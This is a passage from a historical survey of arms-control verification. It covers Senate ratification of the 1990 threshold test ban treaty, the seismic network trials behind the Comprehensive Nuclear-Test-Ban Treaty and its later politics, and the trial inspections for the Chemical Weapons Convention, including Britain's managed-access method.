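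Washington had favoured CORRTEX and Moscow had favoured seismology, and the protocol gave each country the right to use either. Some outside experts who wrote to the Senate thought this was a waste of money. One statement in the Congressional Record put the cost of a single CORRTEX measurement at 5 to 10 million dollars, and the cost of installing 20 seismic stations across the Soviet Union at about 5 million. The physicist Richard Garwin expected the United States to pass up many of its chances to use CORRTEX because the extra confidence would not be worth the price. Garwin still urged the Senate to approve the treaties, as did the statement in the Record.

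### What the Intelligence Committee found

The Intelligence Committee's report of September 1990, which judged the monitoring sufficient, also considered how the Soviets might hide a large violation. They could explode 300 kilotons in a huge cavity so that it looked like about 35, but the cavity would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take years to build and might still attract attention. It would also have to muffle the explosion by a factor of nearly nine, about twice what the administration thought credible. The Soviets could instead set off several explosions close together to confuse the seismic readings, or test in deep space, which would break another treaty and require a convincing cover story. No witness from the executive branch expected them to try any of these methods.

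The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. The record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and the committee doubted that slight breaches had a military purpose. It could be this definite because American estimates of past Soviet yields had come down. The joint experiment, which included the first American on-site measurement at Semipalatinsk, must have contributed to the lower estimates. The committee still thought the earlier uncertainty had justified negotiating stricter protocols.

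Although the experiment had helped to lower the estimates, the administration did not accept the committee's view of past compliance. It told Helms that same month that no available information would cause the President to change the finding of likely violations. Helms told the Senate that many experts believed the Soviets had exceeded the limit at least 24 times.

### Inspectors as spies

The committee worried more that Soviet inspectors in Nevada would collect secrets about American weapons. It also saw a risk that Soviet intelligence would target American inspectors in the Soviet Union. The agencies responsible had not finished a joint assessment of these risks or found all the money for security. The committee recommended that the Senate attach a condition barring the President from bringing the treaty into force until he had certified that the United States was ready to receive Soviet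 inspectors.

The White House tried to make the condition unnecessary. On 13 September the National Security Adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that the security measures had to be in place before Soviet personnel arrived, and that the administration would do nothing under the treaty that endangered vulnerable programmes. Boren (1990), the committee's chairman, said in his speech *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* that the letter satisfied him personally. He feared that a condition would delay the treaty and could make the United States miss a chance to monitor a Soviet test. William Cohen, the vice chairman, would still have preferred a formal certification, which the letter did not promise, but the Senate accepted the letter in place of a condition.

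Garwin thought the danger was small because the inspectors would be watched more closely than many foreign agents already in the country. But the inspectors would also be inside a test site that most of those agents could never enter, so the committee had reason to ask for precautions.

### The vote

The Foreign Relations Committee approved each treaty by 19 votes to 0 on 14 September, and the full Senate took them up on 25 September, with two hours set aside for debate. Much of the discussion was about matters other than verification. Senators asked whether later presidents would be bound by what officials had told the Senate about the treaty's meaning. They also went over five "safeguards" the military wanted, such as continued underground testing and healthy weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0.

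The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American teams never used their new right to measure one.

### Why 1990 and not 1987

In early 1987 enough senators opposed the treaty to defeat it, but in 1990 nobody voted against it. Both countries had promised to observe the limit since 1976, so, as Nunn pointed out, approval would not change what the United States did. That made the treaty easy to accept, but it can't explain the shift in the Senate, because it was just as true in 1987. It may even have prolonged the delay, since Washington already had most of the benefit of the limit without ratifying the treaty.

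The treaty also did little to constrain the military. Pell said the 150-kiloton limit allowed all the testing that existing and planned weapons required. This probably helps explain why the vote was unanimous, but not why it took until 1990.

In January 1987 Reagan complained that Moscow had not accepted his proposal for on-site measurement, but by September it had agreed to try the method at its own test site. In December Gorbachev also signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for inspections at Soviet missile bases. He had therefore accepted the principle of foreign inspection before any American lowered a measuring cable at Semipalatinsk. The Republican senator Slade Gorton similarly argued that the testing agreements resulted from better relations and had not helped to cause them.

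The order of events supports Gorton. But agreeing to one experiment is a much smaller commitment than admitting foreign teams every year under detailed rules, and the Soviet Union accepted those rules only after the experiment. Cohen, who had followed the treaties since the early 1980s, called the experiment "crucial" to the protocols and the change in relations "instrumental", which seems about right. Gorbachev's decision made an agreement possible, and the experiment let both sides find out what it would involve before they committed. They might have reached an agreement without the experiment, since the 34 senators had asked for CORRTEX in the protocols and not for a trial. But the Soviet negotiators would then have had to open their test site to a technique they had never seen Americans use there.

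The experiment did much less to settle the scientific argument. In 1987 Reagan hoped CORRTEX would be accurate to about 30 percent, and in September 1990 officials still expected 30 percent at Soviet sites. The experiment also did not change Helms's mind about past cheating. He supported the treaty anyway, less because of the 1988 readings than because the protocol now let the United States measure future tests by the method he trusted.

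Some officials may have had another reason to support the experiment. Frank Gaffney, who had worked on nuclear arms control in Reagan's Defense Department, wrote in September 1988 that time spent on such monitoring techniques would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a complete test ban. People who thought like him could accept the treaty as long as it did not lead to further limits on testing. Before the vote, Lugar and John Warner, another Republican, put on record their view that the treaty did not commit the United States to start negotiating a complete ban.

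## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a tested network and a treaty not in force

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all nuclear testing in 1954, twenty years before Nixon and Brezhnev settled for a limit of 150 kilotons. By 1958 the American and Soviet governments were willing to let their scientists discuss how to police a complete ban. Tests in the air or under water were easy to detect because they give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris that travels a long way. Debris from a test deep underground can stay trapped in the rock, leaving distant stations with only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

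### The Geneva experts of 1958 and the data that followed

When experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July 1958, they had very little evidence on underground explosions. The United States had carried out the first fully contained one, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test, only the previous September. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic stations had detected it no farther than 400 kilometres away. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres based on a recording in Alaska. Console points out that the same day's recording showed many other signals about as strong.

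The experts still agreed on a design. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes a network of 180 "control posts". A British proposal put 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. The experts expected the system to recognise 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10 percent, which the Soviet side put at about 20 events a year and the American side at about 100.

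In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, as part of a series called Hardtack II, and recorded them with many more instruments. The seismic waves were weaker than the experts had inferred from Rainier. This mattered because earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a 5-kiloton explosion registers 0.3 units lower than expected, about twice as many earthquakes could be mistaken for one (10^0.3 ≈ 2). Weaker earthquakes and explosions are also harder to tell apart. In January 1959 the American government told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva system would be good down to about 20 kilotons, not 5.

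Later that year, Albert Latter and other physicists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that a country could make a test's seismic signal about 300 times weaker by exploding the device in a large enough underground cavity.

The new measurements were probably correct, but they widened the dispute. American scientists had made them alone, at an American site, after experts from both sides had signed an agreed report. The correction also raised the number of suspicious events, so Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, the part of the plan Moscow disliked most. Soviet officials treated the data as an attempt to reopen a bargain. When the experts met again at the end of 1959, they could not agree on a joint report.

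By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. They gave up on banning underground tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of that year prohibits only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification system of its own.

The Geneva network was never built, but Console writes that, judging by the performance of later networks, it would apparently have monitored the whole world down to magnitude 3 rather than magnitude 4. American pessimism in 1959 may therefore have been excessive, at least about explosions that nobody tried to muffle.

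The dispute brought money into seismology. By 1970 the United States had spent about 450 million dollars on a research programme called Vela Uniform, which put 125 standard stations into more than 60 countries. Researchers found that single stations were not enough and turned to arrays, groups of seismometers wired to one recording centre. The centre shifts each recording by a small delay so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up on all of them, then adds the recordings together. The signal grows in proportion to the number of seismometers, while the background noise grows only with the square root of that number. An array of 25 can therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to a factor of 5, equivalent to about 0.7 magnitude units.

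### A standing group of seismologists

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until 1973. After the last meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments chose its members, and it adopted its reports by consensus. The group was to design a monitoring system, and it could do this whether or not governments were negotiating a treaty.

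The group had a design on paper by March 1978. More than fifty existing observatories would send data to a few international centres over the World Meteorological Organization's weather-reporting network. The observatories would routinely send short lists of measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each signal. They would send the recordings themselves, called waveforms, only on request, because a telex line of the 1970s carried about 80 bits per second.

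The international centres would locate seismic events but not accuse any country of testing. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Huszar and colleagues, 1986) explains that each country would have access to all the data and decide for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This made it easier for rival governments to take part, and it also meant that the group did not have to answer the hardest question itself.

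After some small trials in 1980 and 1981, the group held three large ones, which it called technical tests.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | October–December 1984 | April–June 1991 | From January 1995 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Measurements | Measurements and selected waveforms | Continuous waveforms, and others on request |
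| International data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

### GSETT-1: sending readings by telex

In 1984 the group mainly wanted to know whether the weather network could carry seismic data. Analysts read measurements off their seismograms, and national offices turned them into coded messages. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington grouped the readings by event, calculated each event's location and broadcast the results to all participants.

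The number of countries makes participation look broader than it was. Romney and colleagues list only one reporting station for the Soviet Union, Obninsk. For at least part of the test, the American data centre supplied the readings for stations in several other countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) acknowledges that the stations were far from evenly spread. As a result, some branches of the weather network that a real system would need had carried no test traffic.

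According to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the weather network transmitted the readings without distortion in many parts of the world, and most of the group's procedures worked.

The group's members disagreed about the purpose of their work. At the March 1986 session, some delegations wanted to tie it to progress on a treaty, and others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The Reagan administration didn't want to negotiate a complete ban at the time. The seismologists could continue for years with no treaty in prospect, which preserved their expertise, but their results put little pressure on governments that didn't want one.

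### GSETT-2: four centres and four answers

In 1987 the group agreed on its next test, and it ran the main phase for 42 days in the spring of 1991. This time stations also sent waveforms, using satellite links and computer networks as well as the weather system. National centres passed the data to international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. These four each analysed the data and exchanged their lists of events daily to reconcile them.

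The communications held up well. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that fewer than 2 percent of 36,000 messages had errors of format. The seismology was much less satisfactory:

- About 20 percent of the 65,000 signal detections reached the centres after the deadline.
- Analysts could not assign more than half of the detections to any event.
- The final bulletins usually came a day or two later than the planned seven days, and a few were more than two weeks late.
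- All four centres reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins.

Some of this happened because about half of the stations were in or near Europe and picked up large numbers of quarry blasts and small mine collapses that no distant station could confirm. But the bulletins also showed larger earthquakes scattered on either side of the plate boundaries where most of them occur, which suggests that many of the locations were wrong.

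Where good stations were close together, the same test gave much better results. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, estimated that the network had detected 90 percent of events down to about magnitude 2.5 in western and northern Norway. The group's basic problem was therefore coverage, which it could fix only if more governments offered stations.

The 1991 report also acknowledged that the group had not yet begun to study how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, although it called the subject crucial for governments. Governments had set up the group fifteen years earlier to help "detect and identify" seismic events.

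### GSETT-3: a rehearsal during the negotiations

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1990 and the United States stopped in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994, so the group planned its third test, which followed the one in 1991, as a prototype of the treaty's monitoring system. That test began full operation on 1 January 1995.

A single centre in Arlington, Virginia, replaced the previous four. A core of primary stations sent it data continuously. Its computers searched the data for signals, identified possible events, and requested recordings from auxiliary stations to locate them more accurately. Analysts corrected the results, and the centre issued a bulletin every day. According to NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the system handled about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system.

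The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) reported that the single centre had run from the first day with only minor interruptions and could do what the treaty would require. In areas with enough stations, the network also detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. This was encouraging for the rest of the world, which did not yet have the stations.

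Recruiting countries took much longer than planned, and many needed money or training from another government. Parts of the system lacked the backup equipment to reach the required 99 percent reliability. The group had not settled how to prove that nobody had tampered with the data. It also wanted better methods for estimating magnitude and depth. Depth is one of the most useful clues for identifying an event. An event 30 kilometres down must be natural, because nobody can drill a hole that deep for a bomb.

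The group aimed to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. The treaty later made that the largest area inspectors could search. NORSAR wrote in 1996 that considerable work remained before the network could locate events that precisely on all continents. Seismic waves travel faster through some regions than others, and an analyst who assumes the wrong speed will misplace every event in a region in much the same way. As with Soviet yields, more stations and more events don't remove this bias. Seismologists had to calibrate the network using events whose true locations they knew, and they held five years of workshops on this in Oslo after the treaty was signed.

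### What the treaty took over

The negotiators wrote much of this design into the treaty. Its International Monitoring System has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, national data centres and a single International Data Centre in Vienna. By August 1996, 32 of the primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary ones were already running in GSETT-3. The auxiliary share was low because the test had relied on whatever stations were available, and too many of those were in Europe, North America and Australia. The Arlington centre kept operating until February 2000 and handed its software to Vienna in stages. Many of the group's members joined the organisation preparing for the treaty.

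The treaty also kept the group's division of labour. The Vienna centre distributes data and analysis, and the member states have to judge whether an event was a violation.

Besides its seismic network, the system includes three others, which detect sound in the oceans, detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. In early 1996 NORSAR considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, so the negotiators were adopting the other three on weaker evidence. The treaty provides for 337 facilities in all. The organisation had certified 303 of them by late 2021, according to Ringdal and colleagues.

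The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Its monitoring system was far from complete, but few new treaties have had such long preparation for verification. Twenty years of trials had produced a design that American, Russian and Chinese experts all knew, which probably saved the negotiators a great deal of time. But the trials had not made a ban possible during the Cold War.

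### Small, muffled and zero-yield explosions

The three tests mainly used natural earthquakes and showed that many countries could jointly detect and locate seismic events. They were not designed to determine whether the network would identify a small explosion that a government was trying to hide.

The United States had tested muffling in 1966 with Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity about 17 metres in radius, which an earlier nuclear test had created. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity, a large reduction but well below the factor of 300 that RAND had calculated.

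Sykes's formula for Shagan River gives a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.48. Reducing the ground motion by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by 1.85, the logarithm of 70, to about 2.6. This is only a rough estimate, because Sykes fitted his formula to much larger tests. But an event of that size is close to the limit that GSETT-2 reached in the best-covered part of Europe, and a network would have to distinguish it from a great many mining blasts and small earthquakes.

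Hiding a test in this way is difficult. The volume of the cavity has to grow with the yield, so a 10-kiloton test needs ten times as much space as a 1-kiloton test. The country must dig the cavity without drawing attention, keep radioactive gas from leaking out and predict the yield well enough not to exceed what the cavity can muffle. Predicting the yield would be especially hard for a state with little testing experience.

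The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion or set a minimum yield, so no seismic network can verify compliance for the smallest tests. During the negotiations the nuclear powers had wanted to exempt very small tests but could not agree on how small. The United States had considered a limit equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton endorsed a zero-yield ban, which the other nuclear powers eventually accepted.

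Under the American reading of the treaty, a state may conduct "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. An experiment that goes slightly further releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy and breaks the treaty, but it looks the same from outside. A yield equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT, for example, is less than a five-hundred-thousandth of a kiloton. To tell the two kinds of experiment apart, governments would have to let visitors into their most secret test facilities, because more monitoring stations would not help.

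CORRTEX was not an option either, because it needs advance notice of a test. Under a complete ban, investigators have to start from a suspicious signal and then look for evidence. The treaty therefore provides for on-site inspections, in which a team searches for aftershocks, radioactive gas and signs of digging. An inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The organisation held large-scale rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but it can't carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force.

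### The Senate vote of October 1999

Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who had voted for the threshold treaty in 1990, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. He refused to hold hearings until the Senate had considered two other agreements he wanted to defeat, one on missile defence and one on climate. The treaty stayed in his committee for two years while its supporters demanded a vote.

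On 30 September 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered Senate Democrats a vote on the treaty within days. Republican opponents led by Jon Kyl had been counting votes privately for months and knew they had far more than the 34 needed to block it. The Democrats accepted the offer, apparently without a reliable count. The committees held their main hearings in the first week of October, and the floor debate began on 8 October.

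The treaty's supporters soon saw that they would lose. Clinton asked the Senate to postpone the vote, and so did 62 senators from both parties, in a letter that John Warner and Daniel Patrick Moynihan organised. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused to change it. On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes, 18 fewer than it needed. Four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it, although one answered "present".

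One of the opponents' two main arguments was that the United States could not verify a ban at zero yield. Shortly before the vote, the press reported that the Central Intelligence Agency could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Senators also remembered an event near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya in August 1997, which American officials had at first suspected was a nuclear test. Seismologists placed it under the sea, well over 100 kilometres from the site, and a panel of outside experts advising the agency concluded that it was almost certainly not an explosion. Supporters could cite the case as a success for seismology, but opponents could reply that it had taken months to resolve.

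The treaty's opponents also argued that the United States might not be able to find faults in its ageing weapons without nuclear tests. The laboratories would have to rely instead on computer models, subcritical experiments and inspections of dismantled warheads. Much of the equipment for this programme, called stockpile stewardship, did not exist yet. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told the Senate that they expected the programme to work but could not guarantee it. Six former secretaries of defence wrote to oppose the treaty, largely on these grounds.

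No verification trial could have answered this objection. The Group of Scientific Experts had studied how to detect other countries' explosions, but even a perfect network would have made no difference to a senator who thought the United States might need to test again. The threshold treaty hadn't raised this problem because it allowed testing to continue.

The administration replied that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several of his predecessors supported the treaty. Clinton had also promised to consider withdrawing from it if his officials could no longer certify an important type of warhead without testing. His officials argued that a test small enough to escape detection would have little military use. The Senate had applied the same standard of effective verification in 1990.

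Richard Lugar had supported the 1990 treaty, but he and Warner both voted against this one. Lugar complained about the rushed schedule but also said he doubted the treaty could be verified or enforced. The rush hurt the treaty because it left no time to negotiate conditions like those that reassured doubters in 1990, but more time probably would not have produced another 18 votes. The near-perfect party split also suggests that many senators did not base their votes on the technical evidence. Clinton was on bad terms with the Republican majority, which had tried to remove him from office earlier that year.

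### The objections after 1999

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science, examined both arguments in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Its panel, which included a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests if it paid for the necessary people and facilities.

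The panel also judged that the complete network would reliably detect unmuffled explosions of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. A country that tested in a cavity might hide an explosion of 1 or 2 kilotons. The panel thought that a country with little testing experience would find this difficult, and that Russia or China would gain little from it that threatened the United States. Another review by the academies in 2012 reached similar conclusions and again warned that stewardship depended on steady funding and skilled staff.

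These findings are a better answer to the opponents of 1999 than the administration could give at the time. American laboratories have also certified the stockpile every year without a nuclear test. But the reviews did not claim that the network would catch every violation, and a senator who insisted on zero yield could accept all their findings and still vote against the treaty.

North Korea's six nuclear tests, between 2006 and 2017, were the best opportunity to show that the network worked. Ringdal and colleagues report that it detected all six and that the organisation quickly informed the signatories. Although the 2006 test had a yield of less than 1 kiloton and the network was only partly built, more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The network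 did not detect radioactivity after every later test, so for some it had only seismic evidence.

North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they show little about how well the network would detect a concealed one. In May 1998, two days after a larger group of tests, India announced two explosions of less than a kiloton, and seismologists abroad found no signal from either. The network was still a prototype then, and India may have overstated the yields. The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* concludes that the monitoring system can now reliably detect "all but the smallest" test explosions, which fits both countries' records.

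### The 44 states

American approval in 1999 would not have brought the treaty into force, because it must be ratified by all 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule was meant to bring in all the countries that could plausibly build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted India, Israel and Pakistan to be bound from the start. India had already said it would not sign, and it blocked consensus in Geneva partly because the rule put it under pressure to do so.

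Nine of the 44 are missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but did not ratify | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked | Russia |

Several of these states have reason to wait for another to ratify first. China has long given the impression that it would follow the United States. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, while Egypt, Iran and Israel watch what the others do. The Senate's refusal gave other governments an excuse, but some of them might not have ratified anyway. To ratify, North Korea would have to give up testing and India would have to reverse a thirty-year policy, whatever the United States did.

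When Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin presented the move as matching the American position. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations in the network and said it would not test unless the United States did. The revocation was a loss for the treaty but changed little in practice, because eight other states were already keeping it out of force by not ratifying it.

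The monitoring system operates even though the treaty is not in force. Signatories pay for a preparatory commission in Vienna, which runs the network and sends them the data. Governments therefore get most of the verification without ratifying, but they don't get inspections.

### Statements on testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say what kind of tests he meant. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out the tests, said the plans involved no nuclear explosions. Trump said in an interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.

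Putin responded on 5 November by ordering officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests. He repeated that Russia would test only if the United States or another party to the treaty did so. China denied that it was testing and called on the United States to keep to its moratorium.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used a cavity to muffle it. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China rejected the accusation.

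Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, replied that the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The organisation then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below about 500 tons, the level at which it expects to recognise a test, and it could not determine their cause from the seismic data alone. Another American official gave the magnitude as 2.75.

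The rough calculation for Semipalatinsk suggests that a magnitude of 2.75 could come from an explosion of about 6 tons in solid rock, or from one of 1.4 kilotons muffled as well as the Sterling test. A small earthquake or a mine could also produce it. The formula was not made for the Chinese site or for such small events, but the range shows how hard it is to infer yield from the signal once someone alleges muffling. Inspectors might have found more evidence if they had reached the site soon after the event, but no government could ask the organisation to send them because the treaty was not in force.

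## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its trial inspections

Seismic stations can record a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but making chemical weapons produces no comparable signal. A plant that makes nerve agent can look much like one that makes pesticide, and a shell filled with mustard gas looks much like one filled with explosive. Inspectors checking a ban would therefore have to enter factories and military depots, most of which would have nothing to do with chemical weapons but would hold other secrets. Governments ran dozens of trials to find out whether inspectors could check such a site without exposing its secrets.

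The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but states could still make and store it. In 1972 governments agreed on a simple treaty that banned biological weapons outright. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that the United States and Britain in particular would not accept a similar text for chemical weapons, which armies had used repeatedly and valued more than biological weapons. In 1984 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on the structure of a joint draft, known as the rolling text, which delegations revised from year to year.

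Under this draft, states would declare the plants that handled certain chemicals, and inspectors would routinely visit those plants. The draft ranked the chemicals by risk in three lists, called schedules. In the final treaty, Schedule 1 contains the weapons and ingredients with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains ingredients that industry uses on a modest scale. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

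A government could also demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site it suspected. These inspections were more sensitive than routine ones, which might expose a chemical company's trade secrets, because they could bring foreigners into a nuclear weapons plant. The United States had nevertheless proposed in 1984 that no state should be able to refuse one, and its officials spoke of inspections "anytime, anywhere". The United States risked little by proposing this while the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle, and American officials had to think about what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States.

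### Rehearsals in nineteen states

In September 1988 a working paper at the Conference on Disarmament set out how states could rehearse the draft's inspections on their own territory. Conference on Disarmament (1990) lists 17 reports on such trials from that year's session. The Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists another 13, and its report of the same title (1992) adds three. These 33 reports came from 19 states, counting the two Germanies separately. Several states had already reported in 1989.

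The states that held trial inspections included both superpowers, most of their main allies, India, Iran, Yugoslavia and Egypt. Canada held one of its trials at a pharmaceutical plant in Quebec. For its first practice challenge inspection, France chose an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive". In February 1991 New Zealand reported on a trial, and a year later Australia reported on one at a plant in the lowest-risk category, a category negotiators were still arguing about.

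In most of these trials, a government inspected its own site, but some states later worked in pairs: Canada with the Netherlands, Germany with Britain, and Poland with the Soviet Union. Egypt was among the first developing countries to report a trial, but it has never joined the convention.

### A chemical plant in West Germany

On 9 February 1989, West Germany tested a routine inspection at a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical used in medicines, pigments and resins. Conference on Disarmament (1989) includes its report. The case was difficult because the same equipment also made about 30 other products. The firm made the listed chemical for only a few weeks a year, had ten times the capacity it needed, and could switch to another product within a week. The inspectors could see what the equipment was able to make, but they needed records and samples to find out what it had made.

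The inspectors visited the firm in January to agree on the rules. The two sides sorted confidential information into two groups. The inspectors could read papers on quantities but had to leave them locked up at the plant. They could not see temperatures, pressures and reaction times, because they did not need this information and competitors could use it. The firm also covered the names of its suppliers and customers in the documents it showed them.

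Five inspectors then did the whole inspection in one day. They compared the amount of raw material the firm had bought with the amount of product it had made, sold and stored. If 100 tonnes of raw material should yield 90 tonnes of product, for example, but sales and stocks add up to only 60 tonnes, the firm has to explain where the rest went. The German figures matched within the technical margin of error. A large company's purchase, storage and sales records also depend on one another, so the firm would have had to falsify many of them consistently.

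The inspectors checked for weapons with a chemical test that revealed little else. They mixed all their samples and looked for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic carbon compounds. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine. According to the management, none of the declared substances contained any of these, so a trace of one would have been suspicious. The laboratories found no sign of a Schedule 1 chemical.

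West Germany called the trial a success but acknowledged that its method would not work as well at a small firm with fewer records to compare. A large company could also make the same chemical in another part of the complex. In a second chemical-plant report in the same volume, the inspectors could not use the plant's computer to search for undeclared chemicals, because an operator could enter a meaningless code and get the answer "not present". They would have had to search the entire warehouse, and they did not have time.

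### Six hours at an ammunition depot

In August 1989 West Germany also rehearsed a challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes a site of about 150 hectares with some 35 ammunition stores. The inspection team had two chemical weapons specialists, two safety experts and an expert on how depots work. An officer played the role of the observer from the accusing state.

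The inspectors questioned the commander, toured the site by bus and walked through the offices, workshops, medical station and scrapyard. They looked for signs that the staff worked near poison, such as protective clothing, decontamination equipment, special treatment of liquid waste and stunted plants. These signs were more informative than expected, because a depot that stores nerve agent needs rescue equipment and careful staff, and the lack of either is hard to hide.

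The inspectors spent little time on the ammunition. Some of it was in sealed containers, and they looked inside only two of the stores. The team's experts explained how an X-ray machine, or even a stethoscope, could usually show whether a shell contained liquid. The inspectors stopped after about six hours because they did not expect to learn anything more.

West Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion "with sufficient certainty" without seeing secrets. The trial supports only part of this conclusion. The depot held no chemical weapons and the inspectors found none, which showed that an honest host could clear itself in a day. The trial did not test whether inspectors would catch a dishonest host, because the organisers hid nothing for them to find. If one of the 35 stores had held chemical shells, two stores picked at random would have included it only about one time in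 17. The depot also had a few days' notice, which a dishonest host could have used to move the shells.

### How Britain developed managed access

A British proposal of 1986 had tried to soften the American demand. A challenged state would have to let inspectors in, but in exceptional cases it could protect a secret by offering other proof of compliance. According to Hansard, the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the approach under discussion in Geneva came largely from this proposal. But nobody knew whether inspectors would accept such proof, so Britain began a series of practice challenge inspections at its own defence sites.

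The first two trial inspections took place at ordinary ammunition depots, in October 1988 and March 1989. They showed that the accusing state has to describe the site precisely, or the two sides will argue about where the inspectors may go. They also showed that a depot could send away a considerable quantity of ammunition in 48 hours, and that five inspectors were too few to both search a large site and watch its exits. Hansard (1989) records that Waldegrave presented these findings in Geneva in June 1989 as part of a "comprehensive programme".

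Britain then moved on to more sensitive sites. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes what went wrong in the early trials. The hosts tried to protect everything and gave access only gradually, so the inspectors had to argue for every building. When the inspectors finally got into one and found it empty, the hosts looked guilty for having resisted so hard, and the inspectors demanded more access.

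The British therefore let the inspectors choose, a procedure they named random selective access. They used it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, and again at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. One building at the second site was especially secret, and the inspection there went as follows:

1. The hosts divided the building into about 40 zones, which did not always match its rooms.
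2. They told the inspectors that they could not have free access but could enter up to 20 percent of the zones, and that the choice was theirs.
3. Staff covered sensitive objects in the chosen zones. The hosts judged each covered object or area too small to hide anything relevant to chemical weapons.
4. In the most secret zones, the hosts divided the space again and offered another choice.

One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team still could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

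Cooper also claims that the free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building, because the hosts could not have predicted which zones the inspectors would pick. This is too strong. If the inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random, their chance of finding hidden weapons depends on how many zones contain them:

| Zones with chemical weapons | Chance of choosing at least one |
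|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

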